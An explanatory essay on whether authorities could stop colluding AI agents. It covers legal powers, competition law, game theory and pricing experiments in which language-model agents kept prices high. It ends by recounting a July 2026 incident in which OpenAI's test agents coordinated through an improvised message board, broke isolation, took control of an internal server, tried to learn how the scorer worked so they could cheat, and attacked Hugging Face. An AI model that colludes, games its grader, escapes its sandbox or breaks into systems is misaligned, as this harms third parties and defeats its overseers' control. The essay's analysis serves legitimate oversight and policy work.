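# Shutting Down AI Systems That Collude: What Public Authorities Can Do, and the Limits

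## The claim that authorities would pull the plug

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running code, trading or sending messages, towards a goal with little human direction. Agents increasingly work together, and some of that joint work may break the law or go beyond what their owners allowed. This is called collusion, meaning coordination between agents that benefits them, or the people and organisations they act for, at the expense of others whom the rules protect. Human firms collude when they fix prices, rig bids or divide up markets, and *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026) raises the concern that AI agents could learn to do the same. Other forms of collusion have little to do with markets, as when a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without authorisation in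 July 2026.

A common reply to worries about AI collusion is that somebody would notice and switch the systems off. In the political version of this reply, a regulator, minister or court would issue a shutdown order, a binding instruction to suspend or switch off all or part of an AI system, and the agents would stop. This reply depends on several claims about detection, evidence, law, engineering and timing, and the people who make it rarely spell them all out.

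### Who relies on it

The idea is nearly as old as the electronic computer. In a BBC radio talk of 15 May 1951, "Can Digital Computers Think?", the British mathematician Alan Turing considered machines that might come to think better than people do. He allowed that people might keep them subordinate, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", but only as a concession while arguing that humanity would feel humbled all the same. In another BBC talk that year, he pictured machines conversing with each other to sharpen their wits, and he expected them to take control at some stage. Historians disagree about how much of this he meant as satire. The phrase "strategic moments" implies that whoever holds the switch has to know when to use it, a condition that later versions of the claim tend to drop.

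Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, has applied the idea directly to agents that communicate with each other. At a Harvard event in 2023, he predicted that computers would start talking in a language people cannot understand. *Eric Schmidt on recursive self-improvement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes his answer as "We're going to unplug them all." He said much the same in a TED talk released in May 2025, according to an unofficial transcript on Coconote. At other times he has sounded less certain. In *Mapping AI's Rapid Advance*, an interview for the magazine Noema in May 2024, Gardels pressed him on how and when to pull the plug, and Schmidt talked instead about government testing institutes and Western companies' fear of lawsuits. In December 2024, he expressed a wish for someone who could do it, saying "we better have somebody with the hand on the plug",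 as Fortune (2024) reported.

Campaigners and legislators in 2026 have replaced Schmidt's vague "we" with a public body. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment that would let a minister turn off data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The government has not endorsed it. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, supported the amendment, arguing that the UK "is not truly sovereign on AI if it can't pull the plug", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. In the United States, Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) announced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. Lieu has called it "a common sense idea", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). His Republican co-sponsor,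 Nathaniel Moran, said the aim was to keep people in control of the technology, according to Eastern Eye's *After a rogue AI incident, US lawmakers want the power*.

Legislators who ask for a new power to stop AI systems evidently doubt that the state has an adequate one today, but they are confident that a stop would work once an authority had that power. Some opponents of new rules think no new power is needed. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, holds that existing laws are enough if the authorities apply them, and that if laboratories really cannot contain their experiments "we have to shut the labs down", as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'* reports. President Trump thinks a "strong and smart" president is enough, and he says his administration has already stopped AI executives from doing bad things, according to ITPro's *Trump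 says AI concerns a "hoax"*. These people disagree about where the power to stop an AI system comes from, or should come from, but they largely assume that somebody would know when to use it and that the machines would then stop.

### How an agent runs, and who controls each part

Whether pulling the plug would stop an AI agent depends on what the agent consists of. If an online shop has an agent set its prices, the shop is the agent's principal, the person or organisation it acts for. The agent is built around a trained model, which is a very large file of numbers called the model weights. The company that trained the model, its developer, often keeps this file private and sells access over the internet. Other developers publish the weights. Anyone with a copy of such an open-weight model and enough computing power can run it, and the developer cannot recall it.

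The file does nothing until somebody loads it onto suitable chips, usually in a data centre. Each running copy is called an instance, and thousands can run at once from the same weights. The machines belong to a compute provider, often a cloud company that rents them out by the hour, and they are rarely all in one building. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) notes that the infrastructure behind AI systems is spread over many data centres around the world, with backup systems that preserve the work if one fails.

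An instance takes in text and returns text. A separate and much smaller program, the harness, turns it into an agent. In the shop's case, the harness sends the model its instructions and a record of what has happened so far. The model returns a next step, such as a request to look up a rival's price. The harness carries out that step through a tool, which is software the model can call on, then adds the result to the record and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the task ends or somebody interrupts it. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, compares the model to an actor and the harness to the stage and the script. In *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, he says a harness is 20 to 30 lines of code. The agent's memory of its task is in the record that the harness keeps, so another instance, even of a different model, can continue the task from that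 record.

The harness also needs credentials, such as the password or key that lets it change prices in the shop's system, and a network connection to reach the model and the tools. The operator is the company that uses the whole arrangement.

| Part | What it does | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Store what the model learned in training | The developer; for an open-weight model, everyone who holds a copy |
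| Instance | Runs the weights and produces each next step | The developer if it sells access online, otherwise the operator |
| Harness | Keeps the instructions and the record, calls the model and the tools | The operator |
| Tools and accounts | Let the agent change prices, move money, send messages or run code | The operator, together with the bank, exchange or website at the other end |
| Network access | Connects the parts to each other and to the outside world | The operator, the compute provider and internet companies |
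| Machines and power | Run everything above | The compute provider and the owner of the data centre |

The developer, operator and compute provider can be the same company, for example when a laboratory tests its own model on its own machines. In the shop's case, they are more likely to be three separate companies, possibly in three countries.

"Pulling the plug" can therefore mean several different interventions. NDTV Profit's *AI 'Kill Switch'* lists blocking users' access, revoking network privileges, stopping communication between servers and freezing computing resources. Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* summarises August 2026 guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which advised that ending an agent's own processes may not be enough, and that emergency controls may have to cut the links between agents and the infrastructure that runs their models. Even inside one business,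 it can be unclear who has the right to intervene. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises but does not settle the question of whether the seller or the buyer's head of IT would stop an agent built into purchased software.

### The public authorities

Being able to stop a system is different from being entitled to order a stop. The legal scholar Oren Perez bases a September 2026 paper on this distinction, according to Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained*. Officials seldom control any of the parts in the table themselves. They order someone who does, and which official gives the order depends mostly on what the agents did.

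Competition authorities, such as the US Federal Trade Commission and the European Commission, act against rivals that coordinate their prices or divide up customers. They would handle the case if the shop's agent and a competitor's agent kept prices high together. Financial regulators supervise trading, so a securities regulator and the exchange would handle a case in which two agents manipulated a share price. Product-safety authorities can take dangerous products off the market, including certain AI systems in the European Union. Security and emergency authorities, such as interior ministries and the US Department of Homeland Security, deal with threats to infrastructure and to the state.

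Courts only partly fit this division, because they can issue their own orders, called injunctions, at the request of an authority or an injured company, and can overturn another authority's orders. The British amendment, for instance, would let data-centre operators challenge an order in the High Court. Courts and some regulators can also impose interim measures, which are temporary orders that prevent harm while a case is open. An order to shut down agents in the middle of their work would probably have to be an interim measure, because a full cartel case lasts years.

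### The argument in five premises

In its strongest form, the claim is that when agents collude in a way that threatens serious harm, an authority would stop them before most of the harm is done. This requires neither a single off switch nor perfect enforcement. Agents need chips, electricity and network connections, and the most capable models run in large data centres, which stand on some state's territory and belong to companies with addresses, bank accounts and lawyers. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, says in *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* that a shutdown at the scale of a single building "could be trivially easy". States already break up cartels, suspend trading and recall products, and in June 2026 a US order took two of Anthropic's models offline.

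Five premises together support that conclusion:

1. Somebody would detect the collusion, and an authority would learn of it.
2. Investigators could trace it to particular systems and to a person or company answerable for them.
3. An authority would have the legal power to stop those systems.
4. The order would reach every copy that matters.
5. The stop would come in time and would do less harm than it prevents.

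The second premise covers both technical attribution, which establishes which system did something, and legal attribution, which establishes who must answer for it. Investigators can succeed at one and fail at the other. In the fourth premise, a copy "matters" if it could continue the collusion after the others have stopped. An idle copy of the same weights on a student's computer does not matter unless somebody uses it for that purpose. The fifth premise compares what happens under the order with what would have happened without it, so damage to hospitals, shops and other customers who depend on the same system counts against the order.

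People who sell and run security software have made a similar list. When the American company CrowdStrike launched a kill switch for agents in November 2026, Ariel Parnes of the rival firm Mitiga said the hard part was "knowing which one to stop, in time, and proving afterward what it did", as quoted in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*. Parnes covered detection, attribution and timing but left out legal power, presumably because a company needs nobody's permission to switch off its own agents. Other critics focus on one premise. *Secret Collusion*, an Alignment Forum post about hidden messages between agents, opens with Schmidt's Harvard remark and answers it solely on the grounds that people may not be able to detect when it is time to unplug.

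### Why the conclusion needs all five

A chain of this kind fails if any one link fails. A regulator that sees prices rise in step but cannot tell which systems are responsible does not know who should receive a shutdown order. If it can identify the systems but has no power over them, it can only publish a report. An order that binds one cloud company does not stop a copy that the operator runs with another, and an order that arrives after the agents have moved the money comes too late to prevent the loss.

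Making one premise easier to satisfy can also make another harder. An authority that cannot identify the colluding instances might shut down the whole data centre or every instance of the model. This reduces the need for precise technical attribution but makes the fifth premise much harder to satisfy, because the order also affects every innocent user. Requiring firm proof before acting protects those users but delays the shutdown.

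Because the conclusion needs all the premises at once, moderate doubts about each add up to a large doubt about the whole. Write P(2 | 1) for the probability that the second premise holds given that the first does, and so on. Then

P(successful stop) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3) × P(5 | 1, 2, 3, 4).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the five factors is 80%, which most people would call likely. The product is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the authority would fail about two times out of three. At 90% a step, the product is 59%. Being 90% sure that the authority would succeed requires about 98% at every step. Four steps at 95% and one at 40% also give about 33%, so one doubtful step can lower the product as much as moderate doubt about all five.

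This kind of arithmetic can mislead, because almost any plan looks hopeless when it is divided into enough steps. Each figure must be the chance that a step succeeds given that the earlier ones have, and success at one step is often evidence that the next will succeed too. Suppose that in half of all cases the agents are clumsy and plan in plain English on the operator's own servers, so each step succeeds 95% of the time. In the other half the agents are careful, and each step succeeds 65% of the time. The average for any one step is still 80%, but the chance of getting through all five is about 44%, because the successes cluster in the clumsy cases. Someone who multiplied the averages would get about 33%, which is too pessimistic. They would also miss that the stop succeeds in about 77% of the clumsy cases but only about 12% of the careful ones.

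## What counts as collusion between AI systems, and what makes it illegitimate

An authority that wants to stop AI agents from colluding first has to decide which joint behaviour counts as collusion, because agents work together all the time for ordinary reasons. A travel company may have one agent look for flights while another books hotels, and the trip will go wrong if they don't share the dates.

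*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) describes collusion as secretive cooperation between two or more parties at the expense of others, and then uses "AI collusion" more broadly for any unwanted cooperation between AI systems. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) starts from the economics of cartels, where collusion usually means that several actors deviate together from prescribed rules or norms to gain an advantage at others' expense. The word "unwanted" leaves open who must object, since the managers of two firms may welcome a high price that their customers do not want. A definition that requires a broken rule leaves out two shops that keep prices high merely by watching each other, although their customers may pay as much as they would to a cartel.

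The definition given earlier avoids both problems because it counts coordination as collusion only when it comes at the expense of others whom the rules protect. Whom the rules protect depends on the setting. Competition rules protect a shop's customers from coordinated prices, but not a rival from losing sales to a better product. A company's internal rules protect the company itself, so its agents can collude against it. For example, if one agent writes software and another checks it, they collude when the checker passes faulty work so that both score well. Hammond and colleagues note that several AI safety methods depend on one model checking or opposing another, and may fail if the models learn to cooperate.

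This definition requires neither secrecy nor intent, since agents could agree on prices in a public forum, and intent is hard to ascribe to a simple trading algorithm. A high price alone does not amount to collusion. Hammond and colleagues recount that in 2011 two simple pricing bots on Amazon reacted to each other's prices until both listed a biology textbook at $24 million, but neither seller stood to gain from a price that nobody would pay.

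### Coordination and coincidence

Agents coordinate when one agent's choice depends on what it expects another to do, or on what the other has told it. Competing shops also watch each other, so this dependence alone is not collusion. Tacit collusion differs from ordinary competition because the agents hold back from competing, without communicating or agreeing to do so. For example, a shop's agent could win customers today by undercutting its rival, but holds back because it expects the rival to respond with lower prices tomorrow. In explicit collusion, the agents communicate or agree. Hammond and colleagues doubt that the distinction between tacit and explicit collusion will stay clear for AI agents, whose communication can look very different from human communication.

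Two agents can also behave identically without coordinating. Copies of one model are especially likely to do so because they share the same weights. If a thousand instances receive the same news about a falling share, most of them may decide to sell without consulting one another. Idowu and colleagues consider telling coordination from correlation the fundamental challenge of monitoring AI agents, because shared training data, similar designs and a common environment can all make behavior look planned.

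AI agents can coordinate without exchanging messages or threats. An agent that knows its rival runs the same model could reason that the rival will probably reach the same decision, and keep its price high for that reason. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning superrationality in 1983, and Hammond and colleagues discuss it as a feature of encounters between similar AI agents. It counts as coordination because the agent would choose differently if it learned that the rival used other software, but an outside observer would see only two copies of a model charging the same price, which could also be coincidence.

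### What competition law covers

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements and concerted practices between undertakings (businesses) that restrict competition. British law has a similar prohibition. All three require at least two independent businesses and some understanding between them.

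In a concerted practice, the loosest form of understanding, firms knowingly cooperate instead of taking the risks of competition, but do not necessarily make an agreement. Addleshaw Goddard (2026), a law firm's briefing on AI agents and cartels, cites the Eturas case, in which Lithuanian travel agencies used the same booking software, which capped the discounts they could offer. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed in 2016 that the agencies could be liable if they knew about the cap and had not publicly distanced themselves from it. Cooperation between rivals can be lawful, and the briefing notes that Article 101(3) and its British equivalent exempt some collaboration whose benefits reach consumers, for instance in research and development.

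Parallel pricing without any such understanding is generally lawful. If a petrol station raises its price after reading the sign across the road, it is only responding to public information, as any competitor would. Donald Turner, an American antitrust scholar, argued in 1962 that a court would struggle to word a remedy, because it can hardly order sellers to set prices as if they had no rivals. Many economists and lawyers also believed that firms could rarely keep up collusion without talking to each other.

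AI agents may undermine that last belief. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a position paper presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that the law tolerates tacit collusion only because it is difficult and unstable among people. The paper also sets out the opposing view, that machines should not face a stricter standard than executives who read the same prices and draw the same conclusions. Turner's argument is also somewhat weaker when software sets the price, because a court could order a firm to keep a rival's past prices out of its agent's inputs but could not make a manager forget them.

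Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) applies the current rules to four situations that the legal scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke described. Its *AI and collusion* (2026) calls it "unambiguously illegal" for rivals to agree on prices and use software to carry out the agreement. In 2016, the CMA found that two online poster sellers had done this on Amazon. Rivals can also break the law by exchanging sensitive information through a shared pricing service. The law is less certain when each firm uses its own software that reacts predictably to the others, or when advanced agents learn to coordinate by themselves. The prohibition covers such conduct only if it amounts to an agreement or concerted practice, although the CMA has other powers that do not require finding one.

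A cartel requires at least two independent businesses, so one firm's own agents usually cannot form one with each other. The US Supreme Court held in Copperweld (1984) that a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary cannot conspire together under section 1 of the Sherman Act, and EU courts treat a parent and the subsidiaries it controls as one undertaking. Two programs inside one company are even less independent. Whether agents can form a cartel depends on whom they work for, not on which models they run on, since two instances of the same model may represent rival shops. The agents that broke into Hugging Face all worked for OpenAI, so their cooperation, if illegal, would violate computer intrusion laws rather than cartel law.

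### Three standards, five cases

People who call collusion illegitimate may mean that it is unlawful, that the agents' principals did not authorise it, or that it harms third parties. These standards often lead to the same conclusion, but an authority cannot treat them as interchangeable.

Legality gives an authority its grounds for acting, but it misses harmful conduct that no law yet forbids. Authorisation depends on what each principal permitted and on limits too obvious to write down, so it covers agents that act far outside their task. But authorisation is of little use against a cartel that managers ordered. Harm to third parties covers lawful tacit collusion, but it also covers much behaviour that nobody should prohibit, such as a price cut that ruins a weaker competitor.

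For a public shutdown order, it makes sense to call collusion illegitimate if it is unlawful or goes beyond what the principals authorised. Harm alone is a reason to consider changing the law. Harm also matters greatly when an authority decides whether the benefits of stopping the agents outweigh the drawbacks. Five cases show how much these standards can differ.

| Case | Collusion? | Unlawful? | Unauthorised? | Harmful to third parties? |
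|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rival shops' pricing bots learn to match each other's high prices | Yes, tacit, if each holds back from undercutting because of the likely response | Usually not | Usually not | Yes, customers pay more |
| Rival firms' agents exchange pricing plans | Yes, explicit | Usually | Depends on their instructions | Usually |
| Identical models sell the same share at the same moment | No | Usually not | No | Possibly, if the price collapses |
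| Agents use a shared workspace that their principal provided | No, while they keep to its purpose | Usually not | No | Usually not |
| Agents jointly refuse a harmful instruction | No | Usually not | Yes, on a literal reading | No, it protects them |

The matching bots follow their owners' instruction to earn as much as possible. If the owners had told them not to collude, the bots' conduct would be unauthorised but probably still lawful. An authority that relied on legality could do little for the customers unless it had a power that applies even without an agreement.

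When rival firms' AI agents exchange plans, their messages provide much of the evidence that is missing in cases of tacit collusion. It is not settled how far a firm is responsible for an exchange it neither ordered nor knew about. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard thinks courts could hold the people in charge responsible for failing to install safeguards, which would be new but consistent with existing case law on exchanges of sensitive information. Firms might call an exchange unauthorised to escape liability, so an authority should not accept that claim without checking it.

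The simultaneous sale can do more damage than either pricing case, although nobody has colluded. In *‘Artificial stupidity’ made AI trading bots spontaneously form cartels when left unsupervised*, Rogelberg (2025) quotes Michael Clements of the US Government Accountability Office, who warns of herding when many traders rely on a few AI providers whose models learned from the same data. A market authority that wanted to halt such trading without accusing anyone would need a power based on market disorder.

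Permission to share a workspace covers only the purposes for which the principal gave it. Agents allowed to exchange notes about a coding task exceed that permission if they exchange ways of deceiving the program that grades their work. Rival firms that knowingly let their pricing agents share a workspace may, by giving that permission, have created an understanding that competition law forbids.

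Not all unauthorised coordination between AI systems should be treated as collusion. Suppose a manager tells several agents to delete safety records before an inspection, and they warn each other and refuse. They have disobeyed together, but the rules do not protect the manager's interest in destroying evidence. If the instruction had been legitimate and the agents had merely judged it harmful, their joint refusal would be unauthorised and could count as collusion against their principal. An authority would therefore have to examine the instruction as well as the coordination before shutting down any system.

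### When punishing a price cut keeps prices high

Economists use repeated games to explain why shops tacitly collude even though each could win customers by charging slightly less. Shops set prices again and again, so a shop that cuts its price today may face lower prices from its rival for a long time afterwards.

The position paper on certification simulates a market in which two shops sell similar products that each cost $1 to supply. If they compete, both charge $1.473, the price at which neither can gain by changing its own price alone, and each earns $22.30 per round. If both charge $1.925, the price that maximises their joint profit, each earns $33.75. But when one shop charges $1.925, the paper's demand formula implies that the other earns the most by charging about $1.66. The cheaper shop then earns about $41.17 and its rival about $20.

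Suppose both shops charge $1.925 until somebody undercuts, and then both charge $1.473 forever. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, analyse the same strategy, known as a grim trigger. Write δ, the discount factor, for what a dollar in the next round is worth to a shop today. It is close to 1 for a patient shop and 0 for one that cares only about the current round. Keeping the high price pays at least as well as undercutting if

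33.75 / (1 − δ) ≥ 41.17 + 22.30 × δ / (1 − δ).

The left side is the value of earning $33.75 in every round. The right side is one very good round followed by competitive profits in all later rounds. Solving for δ gives

δ ≥ (41.17 − 33.75) / (41.17 − 22.30) ≈ 0.39.

A shop that undercuts gains $7.42 once and then loses $11.45 in every later round. The high price is stable if a dollar next round is worth at least 39 cents to each shop today. Without the punishment, undercutting would always be profitable. The threat to return to the competitive price is credible because, once both shops charge that price, neither gains by being the only one to change it.

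The punishment does not have to last forever. If the shops return to the high price after one competitive round, the high price is stable when 11.45 × δ is at least 7.42, so δ must be at least about 0.65. The speed of detection matters more. If a shop can undercut for ten rounds before its rival reacts, the grim trigger works only when δ¹⁰ is at least 0.39, so δ must be at least about 0.91. Software that checks every rival's price each hour shortens that delay. Because an hour is so short, a dollar in the next round is also worth almost the same as a dollar now.

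The calculation shows that a high price can last, but it does not show that agents will reach it. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about repeated-game theory in general, which allows many outcomes between competition and monopoly but does not predict which one a real learning process will reach. Researchers have to run the agents to find out.

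### Agents that nobody told to collude

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put pricing programs into a standard model of a market with few sellers. The programs used Q-learning, a method that starts with no knowledge of the market. Each program tried different prices, kept estimates of what each one earned in each situation, and gradually came to choose the most profitable. The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. When one cut its price, the others punished it for a limited time and then gradually returned to the high price. This punishment is stronger evidence of collusion than high prices alone would be. The result held when the researchers varied costs, demand and the number of sellers, but later work found that such outcomes depend on how the programs try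 out new prices and on other technical settings.

A real shop would hesitate to use a program that starts by choosing prices at random, but large language models, AI models trained on vast amounts of text, begin with some knowledge of business and can set plausible prices from the first day. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that pricing agents based on these models quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level on their own. Seemingly harmless differences in the wording of the agents' instructions changed how high prices went, and the researchers traced part of the effect to the agents' concern about starting a price war. According to the position paper on certification, GPT-4, the most capable model in those tests, needed a written record of its plans to sustain the high prices.

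That paper repeated the experiment with a much smaller reasoning model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 that anyone can download. In each of 20 runs, two agents set prices for 300 rounds, starting close to the competitive price of $1.473. Their instructions told them to maximise profit and did not mention collusion. They charged $1.669 on average, about 13% above the competitive price, and captured 44% of the extra profit that perfect collusion would have brought. They captured 61% when explicitly told to collude, so most of the effect appeared without that instruction.

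The same paper concludes that agents still tend to collude tacitly when told not to, but its numbers only partly support this. With that instruction, the average price rose to $1.90, but the agents captured only 19% of the available extra profit (95% confidence interval about −10% to 47%), less than they did without it. This looks more like bad pricing than a disciplined cartel, and the researchers attribute it to confused reasoning. In further tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, similar instructions reduced collusion more effectively.

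AI agents have also colluded by dividing up markets. In a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues, summarised in *Institutional AI* (2026), simulated firms run by language models each specialised in certain products without communicating directly. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, a forum post, describes an experiment in which three buyers and three sellers could message each other over eight auction rounds. Every model tested used the messages to negotiate and enforce minimum prices, which is explicit collusion. The post has not been peer reviewed.

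A study of financial markets shows why researchers have to look at how the agents reach high profits. Winston Wei Dou and Itay Goldstein of the Wharton School, together with a colleague, put trading bots in simulated markets with different amounts of random price movement. The bots learned by trial and error and could not communicate. Rogelberg describes two ways they came to earn more than they would have in competition. In one, the bots traded cautiously until a large price swing triggered a burst of aggressive trading, a threat much like the one in the two-shop example. In the other, a bot that lost money on a risky trade gave up that strategy for good. All the bots became timid, none exploited the others' timidity, and all of them profited. The researchers call this "artificial stupidity".

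The timid bots are a difficult case for the definition. They hold back because they all learned the same wrong lesson, not because they expect a response. That is closer to a shared mistake than to coordination, even though other traders lose just as much as they would from coordination. Bichler and colleagues report something similar in pricing, where an older learning method called UCB kept prices near the permitted maximum when it competed against itself. These results weaken the position paper's assumption that firms can earn more than competitive profits only by colluding.

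The agents' own explanations are also not enough to establish whether they are colluding, because an agent can report its intentions or reasoning accurately and still collude. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine language models in markets with two and three firms and compared their written reasoning with their behaviour. The most collusive model accurately reported that it meant to cooperate, but its stated reasoning did not match how it arrived at its prices. The model whose reasoning best matched its decisions also kept prices above the competitive level.

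### How far the results carry over to real markets

Most of these experiments place identical agents in a small market that never changes, whereas real shops buy different software, pursue different goals and see different data. Keppo and colleagues varied these conditions one at a time, using agents based on DeepSeek-R1, and measured how far prices rose above the competitive level.

| Agents in the market | Price above the competitive level |
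|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| One agent with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent and one adaptive Q-learning program | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most differences between the agents weakened collusion, as the two-shop example would suggest. An agent that gives little weight to the future is less deterred by punishment, and an agent with poor data cannot tell when to punish. Differences in model size hardly mattered, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. The number of sellers has no simple effect, since three agents reached even higher prices than two, but more slowly.

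The software around a model can matter as much as the model itself. Bichler and colleagues simulated a market in which all customers buy from the cheapest seller, so theory predicts prices close to cost. Language-model agents that read the full price history and chose a new price every round kept prices high when competing with each other. When the agents saw only a summary of past results and chose a range of prices for the next 25 rounds, competition drove prices down. A firm could therefore switch between these outcomes without changing its model. The researchers conclude that auditors must examine how a firm has deployed an agent, as well as the agent's model and instructions. They avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning.

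Simulations cannot show how often agents collude in practice because they leave out new competitors, changing tastes, compliance departments and customers who complain to a regulator. The position paper argues that simplified markets probably make collusion look harder than it is, because real markets have stable competitors and predictable seasons that help firms coordinate. That may be true of some markets, but the results for mixed agents suggest the opposite, and laboratory experiments cannot settle which effect is stronger. The CMA says there is no overall consensus yet.

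The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, many of which adopted adaptive pricing software from 2017. In the 2020 version of their study, Assad and colleagues found that adoption raised margins by 28% where two stations competed and by 9% across markets with at least two stations (quoted in Hammond and colleagues). The 2024 version adds that margins rose only when all the local competitors had adopted the software (reported in Keppo and colleagues). If the software merely helped a station predict demand, a lone adopter's margins should have risen too. The pattern suggests that the programs weakened competition by responding to each other.

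The petrol study does not prove how the software did it. The researchers had no list of adopters, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in a station's pricing, and they could not inspect the programs' strategies. The software was also much simpler than today's agents. No comparable evidence from real markets exists for language models. Keppo and colleagues consider the practice of using them to set prices too recent to have generated enough public data, although Delta Air Lines has announced that generative AI sets some of its domestic fares. The evidence therefore points to a real risk of tacit collusion between AI agents in markets with few sellers, but it does not show that such collusion is already common.

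### The Moltbook "cartel"

In early 2026, AI agents appeared to be planning a cartel in public. Moltbook, an internet forum where agents post and people may only watch, opened in late January and claimed more than 1.5 million registered agents within days. On 5 February, an agent's account started a thread titled "Stop Building Tools. Start Building Cartels". The post proposed that agents systematically vote for each other's posts and use the resulting reputation to launch a digital token. It predicted that five to ten large cartels would dominate the "agent economy" within six months and invited interested agents to get in touch. Hundreds of comments followed. *The robots are coming* (McCormick and White, 2026) reports that many of them discussed how to stop members from defecting, which is the problem that punishment solves in the two-shop example.

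It is not clear how much of this the agents came up with themselves. People sign their agents up to Moltbook and can tell them what to post. LLRX's *Agentic AI in the Wild* notes that evidence of human orchestration on the platform later emerged. McCormick and White quote a cybersecurity lecturer who called Moltbook "a wonderful piece of performance art". The thread has apparently disappeared from the site.

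Even if agents wrote every word unprompted, the thread shows only a proposal and a discussion. Neither Addleshaw Goddard nor McCormick and White report that any agents then voted as a group, issued a token or fixed a price. Both treat the thread as an example of agents learning to collude by themselves, and McCormick and White place it under "autonomous tacit collusion". But a written invitation to join a cartel is explicit, and it would probably make an investigator's work easier. To show collusion, the investigator would need records of accounts acting together after the exchange and some idea of who was harmed. To show a breach of competition law, they would also have to show that the agents represented separate businesses and that the plan concerned something on which those businesses compete.

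## The Hugging Face incident: who noticed, who traced it and who stopped it

Unlike the Moltbook thread, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was undoubtedly joint action, and the agents' messages and written reasoning survive. It is the best-documented case of unauthorised coordination among AI agents, and it should have been easy to stop. OpenAI had trained the models, kept their weights private and ran the agents itself, so it could switch them off without a court or regulator. The agents also described much of what they were doing in readable English.

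### What the agents did

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent had to break into a practice target and bring back hidden text as proof. Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to isolate from one another and from the internet. It had switched off some of the safeguards that its public products use, to measure the models' full hacking ability.

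Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research later examined the records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, now a public product.

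The incident began with tasks that may have been impossible. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of August 2026, OpenAI states that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to get the solutions. But Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents could already produce the right answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they expected it to reject answers obtained by cheating. As far as the researchers could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

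The agents divided up the work. One sent out hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 agents sampled at random had received work from it, directly or through others. Some agents gathered information for the group at the risk of failing their own task. Of 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began, over 90% soon joined in. This was explicit collusion, since the agents communicated to improve their scores at the expense of Hugging Face and of OpenAI, which wanted an honest test.

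### The warnings before the attack

OpenAI dates the first message to 12 May, when an agent in a training run asked whether anyone had a file it could not reach. Other agents found the note the next day and began leaving their own. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet. Around the same time, an internal team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access, but OpenAI does not say what the team did in response.

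On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. The responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation and saw that its agents were using an improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts this alert among several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. Here the monitoring worked, but the responders misjudged how serious the activity was.

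A week later, the agents' heavy traffic knocked out the internal software server that hosted the board. When staff investigated on 5 July, they found that agents had gained administrator control of the server, so they took it offline and paused some evaluations. The replacement server started empty, so the old messages were lost. But the people leading the incident response still did not realise that the agents had been communicating, or why that mattered. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and by the next day agents had built a new board.

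An order to end the June run would probably not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came from runs that started ten days later. The order would have helped only if someone had also worked out why the agents were communicating and fixed the cause before the next run. The erased messages were only part of the problem, because the research model may have learned to look for such channels. According to OpenAI, the model was trained while an earlier board was in use.

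### From the attack to the stop

The agents first extracted internal data from a Hugging Face server early on Saturday 11 July. By that afternoon they were running their own commands there, and within another day they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines.

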